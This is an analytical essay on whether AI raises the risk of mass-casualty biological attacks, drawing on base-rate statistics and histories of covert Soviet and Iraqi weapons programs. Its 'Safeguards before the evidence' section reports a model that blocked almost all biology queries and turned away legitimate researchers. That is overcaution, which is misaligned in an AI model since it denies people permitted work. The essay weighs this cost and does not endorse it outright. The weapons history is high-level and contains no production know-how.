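# What the History of Covert Weapons Programs Says About AI and Mass-Casualty Attacks

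## The argument from rarity and the three ways to read it

States have built biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, all of which can kill on a scale that guns and ordinary bombs rarely reach. Groups and individuals without state backing have also tried to build them, mostly without success. A mass-casualty attack here means an attack meant to kill very many people at once. Since about 2023, AI companies, their critics and weapons specialists have argued over whether AI will make such attacks more likely. Most of the worry concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Much of the evidence on either side is historical.

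Biological terrorism has been rare. The Global Terrorism Database lists more than 200,000 terrorist incidents worldwide from 1970 to 2019. *Going Viral*, a 2022 article in a West Point counterterrorism journal, counts 38 that involved biological weapons. Only three of those caused more than one casualty, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why COVID probably hasn't helped bioterrorists, despite fears* (2022), a shorter article drawn from the same research. The anthrax letters of 2001, the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, killed five people and infected 17 others, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). Meanwhile, more people have advanced training in biology now than in 2001. American universities alone award nearly 10,000 PhDs a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, according to Transformer's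 *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*

Some people conclude from the rarity of mass-casualty attacks that AI adds little to the risk. Others argue that the attacks are rare because the weapons are hard to make, so a technology that makes them easier to make adds a great deal. Neither conclusion follows from rarity alone, because each depends on why the attacks are rare.

### What the base rate is made of

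The *base rate* is how often an event has happened in the past, per year or per person. It depends on two quantities that outsiders cannot observe well. The *attempt rate* is how many serious efforts to carry out an attack begin each year, including those that never become known. The *success rate* is the share of those efforts that cause the intended harm.

In a hypothetical world with one successful attack in twenty years, two groups a year might have made a serious effort and one in forty succeeded, or one group a decade might have tried and half succeeded. If AI raised the success rate to one half, attacks would rise to one a year in the first case. In the second, the rate would stay the same because half of the groups were already succeeding.

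*Uplift* is the increase in a person's or group's chance of success that AI gives over what they could do without it. *Added risk* is the increase in expected attacks or deaths per year due to AI. A student who gains a lot of uplift but has no wish to hurt anyone adds nothing to the risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) expresses risk as the number of actors times the probability that they succeed times the harm if they do. Uplift raises the probability of success, and how much that adds to the total risk depends on the number of actors and the harm.

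Sources also define "uplift" differently. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), it means raising a user to a higher level of knowledge or skill. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), a survey of how people have abused the company's models, uses it to mean the additional harm an actor caused by using AI. Researchers can measure the first kind in a laboratory trial, but they can measure the second only after someone has done harm.

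*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) illustrates how much uplift and added risk can differ. It models one narrow threat, a single person or very small group who engineers a virus to start an epidemic. If AI coaches people through both laboratory work and planning, the number able to engineer a virus rises elevenfold in the model, from about 89,000 to about 981,000, while the yearly chance of an epidemic rises about sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1%. Risk grows more slowly than ability because most of the newly able people have less training, and Righetti assumes such people are less likely to try. These estimates are judgements with very wide ranges. The yearly chance in the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to 13%.

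### Hard to make

On the first reading, mass-casualty attacks are rare because nearly everyone who would want to carry one out is unable to make the weapon. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on methods of AI risk analysis, uses the writer Holden Karnofsky's picture of two groups with little or no overlap: people who know how to make a biological weapon and people who want to make and use one. AI could give the second group the skills of the first.

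Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes this further in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He suspects that ability and motive are negatively correlated. Someone with a doctorate in molecular biology probably has a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose, while the "disturbed loner" who wants to kill lacks the patience to acquire the skill. If so, years of training screen people for temperament as well as knowledge, and an AI system that makes the training unnecessary removes both screens. Amodei adds that by mid-2025 Anthropic's tests suggested that language models might already be giving considerable help with parts of the work, perhaps doubling or tripling the chance of success.

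This follows only if AI removes the particular obstacle that has held people back. If that obstacle was scarce knowledge, a chatbot that can supply it matters a great deal. But the obstacle may instead be tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing or from a teacher and can hardly put in writing, in which case a chatbot matters less unless it can teach that too. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* points out that studies of AI and biology have generally tested whether a model helps someone develop a hypothetical attack scenario or a protocol. Few public studies have tested what that person can then do at a bench. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that with so few past attacks it is hard to say whether knowledge is the real barrier, "or is it something different?"

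So a person can accept that biological weapons are very hard to make and still expect AI to make little difference. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience about the rarity of attacks. They lean toward this view, and Olvera came away thinking that near-term AI may change the difficulty less than outsiders suppose.

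### Rarely wanted

Another explanation from Olvera's interviewees is that biological weapons are bad weapons. An attacker cannot time or aim a virus, and vaccinating one's own side beforehand would give the plan away. For almost any practical goal, a bomb, a gun, a cyberattack or a chemical weapon is cheaper and more predictable. Olvera argues that AI makes those easier as well, so it does not yet much change which weapon an attacker would choose. This argument covers only biological weapons, since it counts chemical weapons among the better tools. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, put the general point more simply, telling Transformer that "most people don't want to do terrorism" and that "they're busy."

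Even most people who want to commit terrorism have reasons to avoid using a contagious disease. *Going Viral* notes that a group with limited aims would have to accept the risk of killing its own supporters. The exceptions are groups that want to end or remake the world, such as apocalyptic cults, because few other means suit that goal. Such groups are rare, especially ones capable of carrying out an attack.

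The strength of this reading depends on how many people could already carry out an attack, and experts disagree widely about that. Olvera asked two of them how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes. One estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and more with the private sector included. The other arrived at 40 to 70. They disagreed about how demanding the work is and whether colleagues would notice it. If the higher estimate is right, thousands of people have been able to carry out an attack for years and haven't, so lack of motive must explain a good part of the record. If the lower one is right, the restraint of a few dozen scientists is very weak evidence of what everyone else would do with the same ability.

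Amodei calls the gap between what models make possible and what bad actors do "the best objection" to his own view. He grants that a months-long project may demand more patience than most disturbed people have, that the attacker might get infected, and that disease does not suit the military fantasies many violent people hold. He still thinks this is flimsy protection, because motives change, ideological terrorists do put in long effort, and a rare motive "only has to materialize once." He would bet that an attack won't happen as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he worries about the combined risk across millions of people and several years.

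Righetti assumes that about 0.3 in a million people with a doctorate in laboratory biology would try to make a virus in a given year, ten times the figure for people with only a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. This appears to be the reverse of Amodei's correlation, though neither source discusses the disagreement. The two may be compatible, since Amodei writes about the wish to kill and Righetti about the choice of a virus as the means, and people who have worked with viruses are more likely to think of using one. But the difference affects how much risk AI adds. If novices seldom choose this weapon, making them capable adds less risk than their numbers suggest. They might choose it more often once it became easy, and Righetti allows for that by doubling their rate of trying in the AI scenario. Attempt rate and success rate are therefore not independent, and we can't tell how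 closely they move together from the historical record, which comes from a time when the work was hard.

### Out of sight

Both explanations so far assume that the record is roughly complete. The *visible share* is the fraction of attempts or programs that ever enter the public record. *Detection lag* is the time between the start of a program or attack and its recognition by outsiders. Suspicion can come years before proof, so the two dates need separate treatment. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, apparently nobody outside the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo noticed its biological attacks as they happened. The Soviet Union hid the extent of its biological program for far longer. Governments also keep some of what they know secret. In a document quoted by Transformer, Anthropic attributes its "limited understanding of the threat actors" partly to restrictions on information.

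An attack that killed thousands would be hard to overlook, even if investigators took a while to identify the cause. Failures, abandoned projects and unused weapons are much easier to miss. Each secret failure means that more people tried than the record shows and that a smaller share of them succeeded, which favours the first reading and makes a technology that raises the success rate look more dangerous. Each secret stockpile means that more people made a weapon than the record shows and then held back from using it, which favours the second. The record is incomplete, but that supports neither more alarm nor less until someone has grounds for saying which kind of case is missing.

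### States, organised groups and lone actors

The readings also need not apply equally to every kind of attacker. A state can pay for institutes, specialists and years of work, and can keep them officially secret. An organised group, such as a cult or a terrorist organisation, can pool money and skills but lacks a government's protection. A lone actor has little beyond their own training and means; Righetti includes very small groups in this category. *Going Viral* separately categorises the insider or "rogue scientist," a highly knowledgeable person with little support from others. Investigators of the anthrax letters concluded that the sender had access to sophisticated laboratory equipment.

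AI offers each type of actor something different. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, expects lone actors to gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, while their limited expertise and the physical work still hold them back. Organised groups can turn the same information into capacity because they have the people and equipment to use it. Safeguards inside an AI model are less effective against insiders, who get past verification and monitoring. States may gain least in relative terms because they are already highly capable, but a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when specialists with advanced facilities use it.

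All three readings could be true at once, each about a different actor: difficulty stops most loners, most organised groups prefer other weapons, and some states have programs nobody has exposed. According to the US Intelligence Community's 2026 threat assessment, as summarised in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), several states likely maintain active offensive biological and chemical programs. An argument from the rarity of attacks will go wrong if it switches from one of these actors to another partway through.

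The kind of weapon also matters, because biological, chemical and nuclear programs leave different traces. Nuclear weapons require scarce materials and large industrial plants, which inspectors can look for. Anthropic left them out of the main analysis in its February 2026 risk report because access to materials limits them more than knowledge does, so AI has less to contribute. Chemical weapons fall in between. Anthropic thinks an attacker would probably have to mount many smaller chemical attacks to reach catastrophic harm, which would give others a chance to detect the campaign. Biological programs leave the fewest traces. Makers of live vaccines, as Anthropic points out, have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, so legitimate and hostile work can look the same from outside, and an outbreak may at first pass for natural disease. The computer scientist Bill Joy, whom Amodei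 quotes, warned about 25 years ago that newer technologies would need neither large facilities nor rare raw materials. The absence of known programs is therefore better evidence that none exist for nuclear weapons than for biological ones, and that evidence may be getting weaker.

### Safeguards before the evidence

In computer security, analysts can check forecasts against breach reports and catalogues of known software flaws, and correct those that turn out wrong. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* puts the base rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era at "effectively zero." Expert judgement can narrow estimates of biological risk, but there is no comparable record of past attacks to check them against.

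AI companies have to act without knowing which reading is right. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology queries, knowing that this would turn away many people with legitimate questions. A refinement in August cut the number of biology queries diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests, though professional research in areas such as virology stayed blocked. If few people want biological weapons, or if AI leaves the real obstacle in place, these restrictions hindered researchers for little gain in safety. But if difficulty was the main thing preventing willing attackers from starting a pandemic, the harm to research was small compared with the danger.

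Anthropic's February report defends such caution without choosing between the readings. It argues that a biological attack could do so much damage that the expected harm is substantial even with few attempts, and that the attack might come without early warning. That is a reasonable case for some protection, but it does not establish how much. The expected harm is the very large damage from an attack multiplied by a very small and poorly known probability, and the readings differ widely on that probability.

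Anthropic has a separate threshold for each kind of actor. The first covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The second covers models that could stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists on a well-resourced team developing new ones. In its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model does not cross the second threshold. It found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model crosses the first, and it applies the safeguards as though this one does.

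## What a short record of rare events can prove

How much such safeguards achieve depends on the attempt rate and the success rate, and a list of past attacks contains neither. It gives a yearly count, which is the product of three quantities:

recorded attacks per year = attempts per year × success rate × visible share

The left side counts successful attacks, so the visible share is the fraction of *successful* attacks that enter the public record. The visible share of failed attempts is probably much lower. Read this way, the equation is true by definition for every weapon and every kind of attacker. But it has three unknowns, so the count determines only their product, not their individual values.

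### Many weak attempts or a few strong ones

The table uses a hypothetical record of one attack in fifty years, or 0.02 a year. Each row describes a world that would produce that record. All the numbers are invented.

| Invented world | Attempts per year | Success rate | Visible share | Recorded attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded | 20 | 0.1% | 100% | 0.02 |
| Sparse | 0.04 | 50% | 100% | 0.02 |
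| Half-hidden | 0.08 | 50% | 50% | 0.02 |

In the crowded world, twenty groups a year make a serious effort and almost all fail. In the sparse world, one group tries every 25 years and has an even chance of succeeding. The half-hidden world has twice as many attacks as its record shows, because outsiders mistake half of them for accidents or natural outbreaks.

Someone who knew only the dates of the recorded attacks could not tell whether they lived in the crowded world or the sparse one. They could tell from the number of failures, which over fifty years is about a thousand in the crowded world and one in the sparse world. Researchers can therefore learn more from failed efforts than from attacks, as long as failures leave traces.

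### The ceiling on uplift

Suppose AI improves every attacker's chance of success. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so a rate of 50% can at most double, while a rate of 0.1% can rise a thousandfold. If every attempt succeeded, attacks would go from one every 50 years to 20 a year in the crowded world, but only to one every 25 years in the sparse world.

Perfect help is unrealistic, but weaker help would also affect the two worlds very differently. Suppose AI multiplies each group's odds of success by ten (another invented figure). In the crowded world, the success rate rises from 0.1% to about 1%, and an attack happens every five years. In the sparse world, it rises from 50% to 91%, and an attack happens about every 27 years. AI adds about eleven times as many attacks in the crowded world as in the sparse one, even though the two had identical records before AI arrived.

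A low success rate leaves room for a large rise but doesn't make one likely. If a 0.1% rate comes from three separate hurdles, each of which stops nine groups in ten, an AI system that removed one hurdle would raise the rate to 1%. Only a system that removed all three would produce the thousandfold increase. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed similarly thought that no single technical step blocks every attempt to build biological weapons, and that removing any one step would not make success certain.

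The ceiling also applies only to the success rate, not to the number of attempts, which may rise once success looks easier. Righetti points out that a person who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to begin than one who expects three months and a 20% chance. This matters most in the sparse world, where few groups try, perhaps because the rest expect to fail. Suppose AI does nothing for the skilled groups there but attracts one novice group a year with a 5% chance of success. The average success rate falls from 50% to less than 7%, which would look like a drop in risk to an analyst who tracked nothing else, but attacks rise from 0.02 to 0.07 a year, three and a half times as many.

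### What fifty quiet years rule out

For the worst kinds of attack, the count is zero. For example, nobody is known to have started an epidemic on purpose in the past fifty years. Medicine has a standard tool for such cases, the *rule of three*. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set it out in 1983 in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from new operations.

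If an attack has probability *p* each year, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For fifty years without an attack, that is about 6% a year. If the yearly risk had been higher, the chance of at least one attack by now would have been above 95%.

The 6% figure is an upper bound, though people easily mistake it for an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, by Quigley, Revie and Dawson, calls it a worst case and proposes 2/(5*n*) as a better estimate of the risk, which gives 0.8% for fifty years. Laplace's eighteenth-century rule of succession, 1/(*n* + 2), gives 1.9%, and the observed frequency is 0%. The bound depends only on the number of years without an event, so fifty such years give the same 6% limit for an attack that kills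 ten thousand people and for one that kills a hundred million. Drug regulators require this bound for side effects that no trial participant has had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that it can make such effects look more common than they are.

When the data contain no events, the estimated risk depends heavily on what a person believed beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) illustrates this with a new X-ray contrast agent that doctors have given to 167 patients without seeing a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the risk. But the old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients, and someone who expects the new one to be broadly similar gets an upper limit of 0.11% from the same data. Starting assumptions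 that statisticians regard as neutral don't settle the matter, because they also give different limits. For mass-casualty attacks, the starting assumption has to come from evidence other than the count, such as program histories, interviews with former weapons scientists and laboratory trials.

Using the upper bound to be on the safe side can make a real danger look less likely. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn girl who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives in an experimental screening program. Her chance of having the disorder depended on how often the test gave false alarms, and it had never given one. That chance was 1.8% using the rule of three's upper bound for false alarms, and 5.3% using an estimate based on everything the doctors knew about the test.

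The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose, in an invented example, that thirty serious efforts are known and none succeeded. The rule of three puts the success rate at no more than 10%. An analyst who adopts 10% out of caution has also assumed that AI can raise the rate at most tenfold. If the true rate is 0.1%, there is room for AI to raise it a thousandfold, so the analyst has overstated today's danger and understated how much AI could multiply it. Most models of attack risk multiply several factors, and Quigley and colleagues warn that multiplying several worst-case figures together gives a result far more pessimistic than any one of them.

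### Telling a small risk from a larger one

Righetti estimated the yearly chance of a lone attacker starting an epidemic at 0.15% without AI and about 1% with it. If those rates stayed constant, the chance of at least one such attack in a century would be about 14% without AI and 63% with it. Yet fifty years of observation would do little to show which rate was correct, because the chance of seeing no attack in that time is 93% at the lower rate and 61% at the higher one.

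So the quiet record is only about one and a half times as likely under the lower risk. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally probable should now favour the lower one by about 60 to 40. To favour it by 20 to 1, they would need about 350 quiet years. A single attack would shift the balance toward the higher figure as much as about 220 quiet years shift it toward the lower one. More generally, Righetti argues that people can't reliably tell a one-in-100 risk from a one-in-1,000 risk without a long run of direct observations, and that they have to rely on judgement when they don't have one.

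The years since chatbots became popular provide even less evidence. If the annual risk had jumped from 0.15% to 1% when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the chance of seeing no such attack in the four years since would be 96%, compared with 99% without the jump. The absence of an AI-assisted epidemic so far is therefore almost no evidence about whether AI has made one more likely.

Dividing the record more finely doesn't lower the upper bound. Fifty years contain 600 months, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.5% a month, which is 6% a year again. Counting each country separately multiplies the observations by about 200, but the risk for the world is then the sum of 200 countries' risks.

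The rule also assumes that the risk is the same every year and that one attack doesn't make another more likely. Terrorism violates both assumptions. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West went from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, so a quiet period may just be the gap between two waves. AI changes conditions further, so fifty years without capable AI can limit estimates of the risk without it, but not of the risk with it. *Dark Speculation* calls the error of ignoring such changes the "Lucretius problem," the writer Nassim Taleb's term for the belief that nothing worse can happen than what has already happened.

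Finally, the strength of a count of zero as evidence depends on how thorough the search was. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm and how long it followed its patients. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city survey in which nobody reports a burglary, which is good evidence of safety if 99% of residents answered but poor evidence if 10% did. Similarly, if outsiders would recognise only half of all attacks, the upper bound from fifty years with no recognised attack doubles from 0.06 attacks a year to 0.12.

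### Programs that nobody has found yet

A covert program is an organised, concealed effort by a state or group to obtain a prohibited weapon. Outsiders may discover one only after many years, so any list of known programs is least complete for the recent past. Insurers face the same problem with accidents that nobody has reported yet, and they add an allowance for them.

To see how large the allowance might be, suppose that outsiders have the same chance of discovering a program in every year that it remains hidden, and that discovery takes fifteen years on average. Both assumptions are invented. The lags then follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution. A program that began ten years ago has a 49% chance of being known today, and one that began last year has a 6% chance. If programs began at an even pace throughout the decade, the known share is the average of all these chances:

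known share = 1 − (*m*/*T*) × (1 − e^(−*T*/*m*))

Here *m* is the average lag and *T* is the length of the period. If *m* is fifteen years and *T* is ten, the known share is 27%. Three known programs from the past decade would then suggest about eleven in all, eight of them still undiscovered. The next table gives the known share for other periods and other invented lags.

| Programs begun evenly over the last | Average lag 5 years | Average lag 15 years | Average lag 30 years |
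|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 57% | 27% | 15% |
| 30 years | 83% | 57% | 37% |
| 50 years | 90% | 71% | 51% |

The result depends heavily on the average lag between a program's start and its discovery, and the obvious way to estimate that lag, averaging it over known programs that began in the past decade, gives a figure that is far too low. None of those programs can have a lag of more than ten years, and programs with short lags are more likely to be known. If the true average were fifteen years, the known programs would average about three. An analyst using that figure would wrongly conclude that outsiders find programs quickly and that few remain hidden. Older programs give a better estimate because slow discoveries have had time to happen, though detection may have been harder or easier then than it is now.

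The count also depends on whether analysts include suspected programs or only proved ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that outsiders first suspect a program after five years on average and prove its existence after fifteen. Of the programs begun over the last ten years, 57% would be under suspicion and 27% proved, so an analyst who counted suspected programs would find about twice as many as one who counted proved programs. The suspected programs will also include some false alarms.

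Lags are known only for programs that somebody eventually found. If a third of all programs stay secret forever, the known share for the past decade falls from 27% to 18%, but the lags of the discovered programs would look the same. Estimating how many programs stay secret forever therefore requires other evidence, such as archives that open after a government falls and reveal programs nobody had suspected. The constant yearly chance of discovery is also a simplification, because one defector or one change of government can expose several programs at once.

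### Hidden failures and hidden successes

Unrecorded efforts can make the true success rate much lower or higher than the recorded one, depending on whether they failed or succeeded. As an invented example, suppose one of ten known efforts to build a weapon succeeded, for an apparent success rate of 10%. If another forty efforts failed and nobody recorded them, the true rate is one in fifty, or 2%, and AI could raise it as much as fiftyfold, to 100%. If the missing cases were instead five successes, the true rate is six in fifteen, or 40%, and AI could raise it at most two and a half times.

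"Success" here means a working weapon, so an unused secret stockpile counts as a success. A secret attack, such as a deliberate outbreak that everyone took for a natural one, would also mean that attacks are more common than the record shows, so the danger was already higher before AI.

Hidden failures don't change the number of past attacks, but they mean that more people were already trying to build weapons, and AI might help them. If AI raised the success rate to 20%, ten efforts would produce two weapons and fifty would produce ten. There may be many hidden failures. Some experts told Righetti that more than thirty times as many people in the United States intend to use the poison ricin as public incidents suggest.

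The cases missing from the public record probably differ by type of attacker. A loner who gives up after a few months leaves little evidence, while a government with a working arsenal has strong reasons to conceal it. If so, the record overstates how often loners succeed and understates how often states do. A single success rate for both groups would hide these opposite errors.

### Anthropic shadow

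Some catastrophes would leave nobody to record them. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this biases estimates of natural risks such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, because people who count past disasters will systematically underestimate the kinds that would have wiped them out.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) illustrates the reasoning with an earlier toy model. Suppose a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening in some past period, and a 10% chance of leaving survivors if it does. Out of 1,000 such planets, 500 escape the catastrophe, and 50 of the 500 that suffer it still have inhabitants. Only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9%, therefore have a catastrophe in their past. Survivors who took 9% as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as the chance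 of survival approaches zero.

Critics accept this arithmetic but reject the conclusion. The online essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* describes hypothetical catastrophes that kill nobody but may turn the sky permanently green. People who still have a blue sky will, on average, have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate implies. But they have no reason to adjust their estimate for this, because the blue sky is also evidence that catastrophes are rare, and that evidence exactly offsets the bias. The essay argues that the same reasoning applies to survival.

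An example using Ćirković's 10% survival chance shows the cancellation. Suppose the survivors are deciding whether the risk of a catastrophe was 50% or 10% (the second figure is invented), and they find no catastrophe in their past. If they don't count their survival as evidence, their clean record is only 1.09 times as likely under the lower risk, so it barely favors that risk. But survival was itself 1.65 times as likely under the lower risk. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.8, which is the ratio of the chances of no catastrophe (90% to 50%) that the survivors would have used if they had never heard of anthropic shadow.

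The dispute is therefore about whether people may treat their own survival as evidence when they could never have observed the alternative. Jonas Moss, who commented on the essay, at first thought they may not. The test case was a game of Russian roulette with two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks a gun at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If survival carries no information, the player should be indifferent about switching guns for a second round. But players who keep the same gun survive both rounds in about half of games, while players who switch survive both in about one game in 1,000. This is a strong argument for counting survival as evidence. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, also denies that the historical record has this bias, and attributes the mistaken belief that it does to a neglected base rate.

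It hardly matters who is right for attacks short of extinction. The size of the supposed bias depends on the chance that a catastrophe leaves nobody to record it. An attack that killed a million people would leave more than 99.9% of humanity alive, so that chance is practically zero and the factor of 5.5 shrinks to 1. Even if a rare kind of attack had a 1% chance of ending humanity, survivors would underestimate its frequency by only about 1%. The chance would have to be 50% for them to underestimate it by a factor of two.

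## State programs that were found late

Four covert biological weapons programs are documented well enough to show how long they stayed hidden and what governments achieved with the money and staff they put into them. The programs were run by the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe).

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. It has no provisions for verification (Leitenberg 1996, *Biological Weapons Arms Control*), so each government had to rely mainly on its own intelligence services to learn whether the others were complying.

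### A weapons program under civilian cover

The Soviet army had worked on biological weapons since the late 1920s. Smithson (2025), who interviewed more than a hundred of the program's scientists, reports in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that by the late 1960s Soviet leaders had a large nuclear arsenal and thought biological weapons less important. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with connections in the Kremlin, changed their minds by arguing that the latest biotechnology should go into weapons. In 1971 the leadership secretly ordered a modern program. It signed the Convention the next year, and in 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made drugs and veterinary products as cover for developing weapons.

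*Nuclear Blindness* (Davis, 1999) dates Biopreparat's founding and funding to 1973 and 1974. Biopreparat grew to 52 sites and probably at least 50,000 employees, and civilian work was never much more than 15% of the activity at any site. The first fifteen years cost at least 1.5 billion rubles, which was a lot for biology but modest compared with the cost of nuclear weapons. The Defence Ministry's own institutes employed about 15,000 more people. Smithson also puts the total at about 65,000, but she counts only 30,000 weapons workers at Biopreparat and places most of the rest of the 65,000 in the military and the agriculture ministry.

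Secrecy inside the program had four levels. At the first level, recruits believed they were doing ordinary research on disease. At the second, superiors told them the work was a defence against an American program. They learned that it was offensive only at the third. Few people knew everything that happened even in their own institute. A scientist who wanted to expose the program therefore had little to reveal, and there was no free press to publish it.

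American intelligence agencies knew even less. In 1963 they believed that the Soviet Union was researching biological weapons, but they had found no factory and no evidence of a stockpile. Two years later, analysts reviewed photographs of Vozrozhdeniye, the Aral Sea island where the program ran its open-air tests. German intelligence files had identified the island as a biological test site. The analysts saw signs of a military facility but would not classify it as a biological one, partly because it didn't look like the American proving grounds.

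In 1969 the CIA judged that the Soviet military was sceptical about biological weapons. Smithson calls this "far off the mark," but it fits her own account of Soviet generals' views in the late 1960s. The judgement may have been roughly right at the time and wrong two years later, after the secret decree. By then fewer people were in a position to notice the change. Davis describes how, after the American renunciation, Western governments closed intelligence desks and cut budgets while their specialists retired or moved to other work.

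### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, caused 96 cases and 66 deaths, according to Soviet reports. Some witnesses put the death toll at about 105, and nobody can check because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*.

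News of the outbreak reached the West in October 1979 through a small Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, trace what followed through declassified documents. On 15 October the CIA considered an accident at a suspected weapons institute as one possible explanation but found the evidence insufficient. After more detailed reports appeared in early 1980, analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from the previous spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military compound in the city. The agencies had held this evidence for months but did not recognise it until émigré rumours led them to look again.

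Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat. This was plausible because anthrax was endemic in the area and vets had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to review its case, and he was not persuaded. Much of the evidence came second-hand from Soviet doctors, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk that April had noticed nothing unusual. American intelligence agencies were also accusing Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that investigators never substantiated. As late as 1989, Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

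In January 1984, the American government nevertheless formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the Convention. The intelligence estimates of that decade turned out to understate the Soviet program, although Doug MacEachin, the CIA's head of arms control, later said that they "went beyond the evidence too many times."

Proof of what happened in Sverdlovsk came only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, had been the Communist Party chief in the region in 1979, and in February 1992 he told President George H. W. Bush that the outbreak had come from a weapons installation. Meselson's team visited the city that June and again in 1993. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military facility. Livestock had died farther along the same line, which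 matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. The team concluded that the anthrax had escaped from the facility.

American analysts were right about the cause, but because people kept dying for nearly two months, they wrongly assumed that the later victims had eaten infected meat. In the 1990s, researchers rediscovered old studies showing that inhaled anthrax can take weeks to cause symptoms. The two sides also continued to disagree about how much anthrax had escaped. The amount matters because a small release could have come from defensive research, which the treaty allows. In 1998 a senior Russian general was still denying that the military was responsible.

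### The defector and the admission

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the whole system. In *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, Hoffman (2010) published internal documents that show how the Soviet leadership reacted. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation. The defence minister objected that sharing information would contradict every earlier Soviet claim, and the Foreign Ministry backed down. On 14 May the British and American ambassadors delivered a formal protest. On 1 August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had instructions to tell his American counterpart that "we have no biological weapons."

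Officials also misled each other. The day after the ambassadors' protest, Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the military industries, sent the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev a letter with a very selective account of the program. Hoffman considers his role before that letter unclear, but Smithson writes that Gorbachev approved a billion-dollar five-year plan for the program in the winter of 1987.

British and American experts first visited Soviet sites in January 1991. Staff had hidden what they could and memorised cover stories, but the visitors left more suspicious than when they arrived. A year later Yeltsin publicly admitted "a lag in implementing" the Convention, and in April 1992 he banned the program by decree. In September a deputy foreign minister said that an offensive program had run from 1946 until March 1992. Leitenberg credits the exposure essentially to Pasechnik, not to the arms control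 treaties of the period or the Soviet collapse. That seems right about how Western governments learned of the program, but the public admission came from a new government with less reason to protect the old one's secrets.

Even good witnesses had trouble being believed. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, defected in 1992, and one American scientist who debriefed him dismissed part of his account as "sheer fantasy." Serguei Popov, another scientist from the program, had been in America for eight years before intelligence officials questioned him. Some doubt about Alibek was reasonable. The CIA and the Pentagon thought he exaggerated how much the program could produce, and many of the most dramatic claims about its research still rest on his word and that of a few colleagues. Visits to former factories later confirmed that the production capacity, at least, was enormous.

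### Iraq before 1995

Iraq dates its program to at least 1974, and Davis notes that much of its first decade is unknown. According to Smithson, the early work was faltering by the late 1970s. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein's government turned to biological weapons as an alternative and restarted the program in 1983. About 500 scientists, engineers and technicians worked on it, and they had a dedicated factory, Al Hakam, from 1988. By mid-January 1991, on the eve of the Gulf War, Iraq had filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads.

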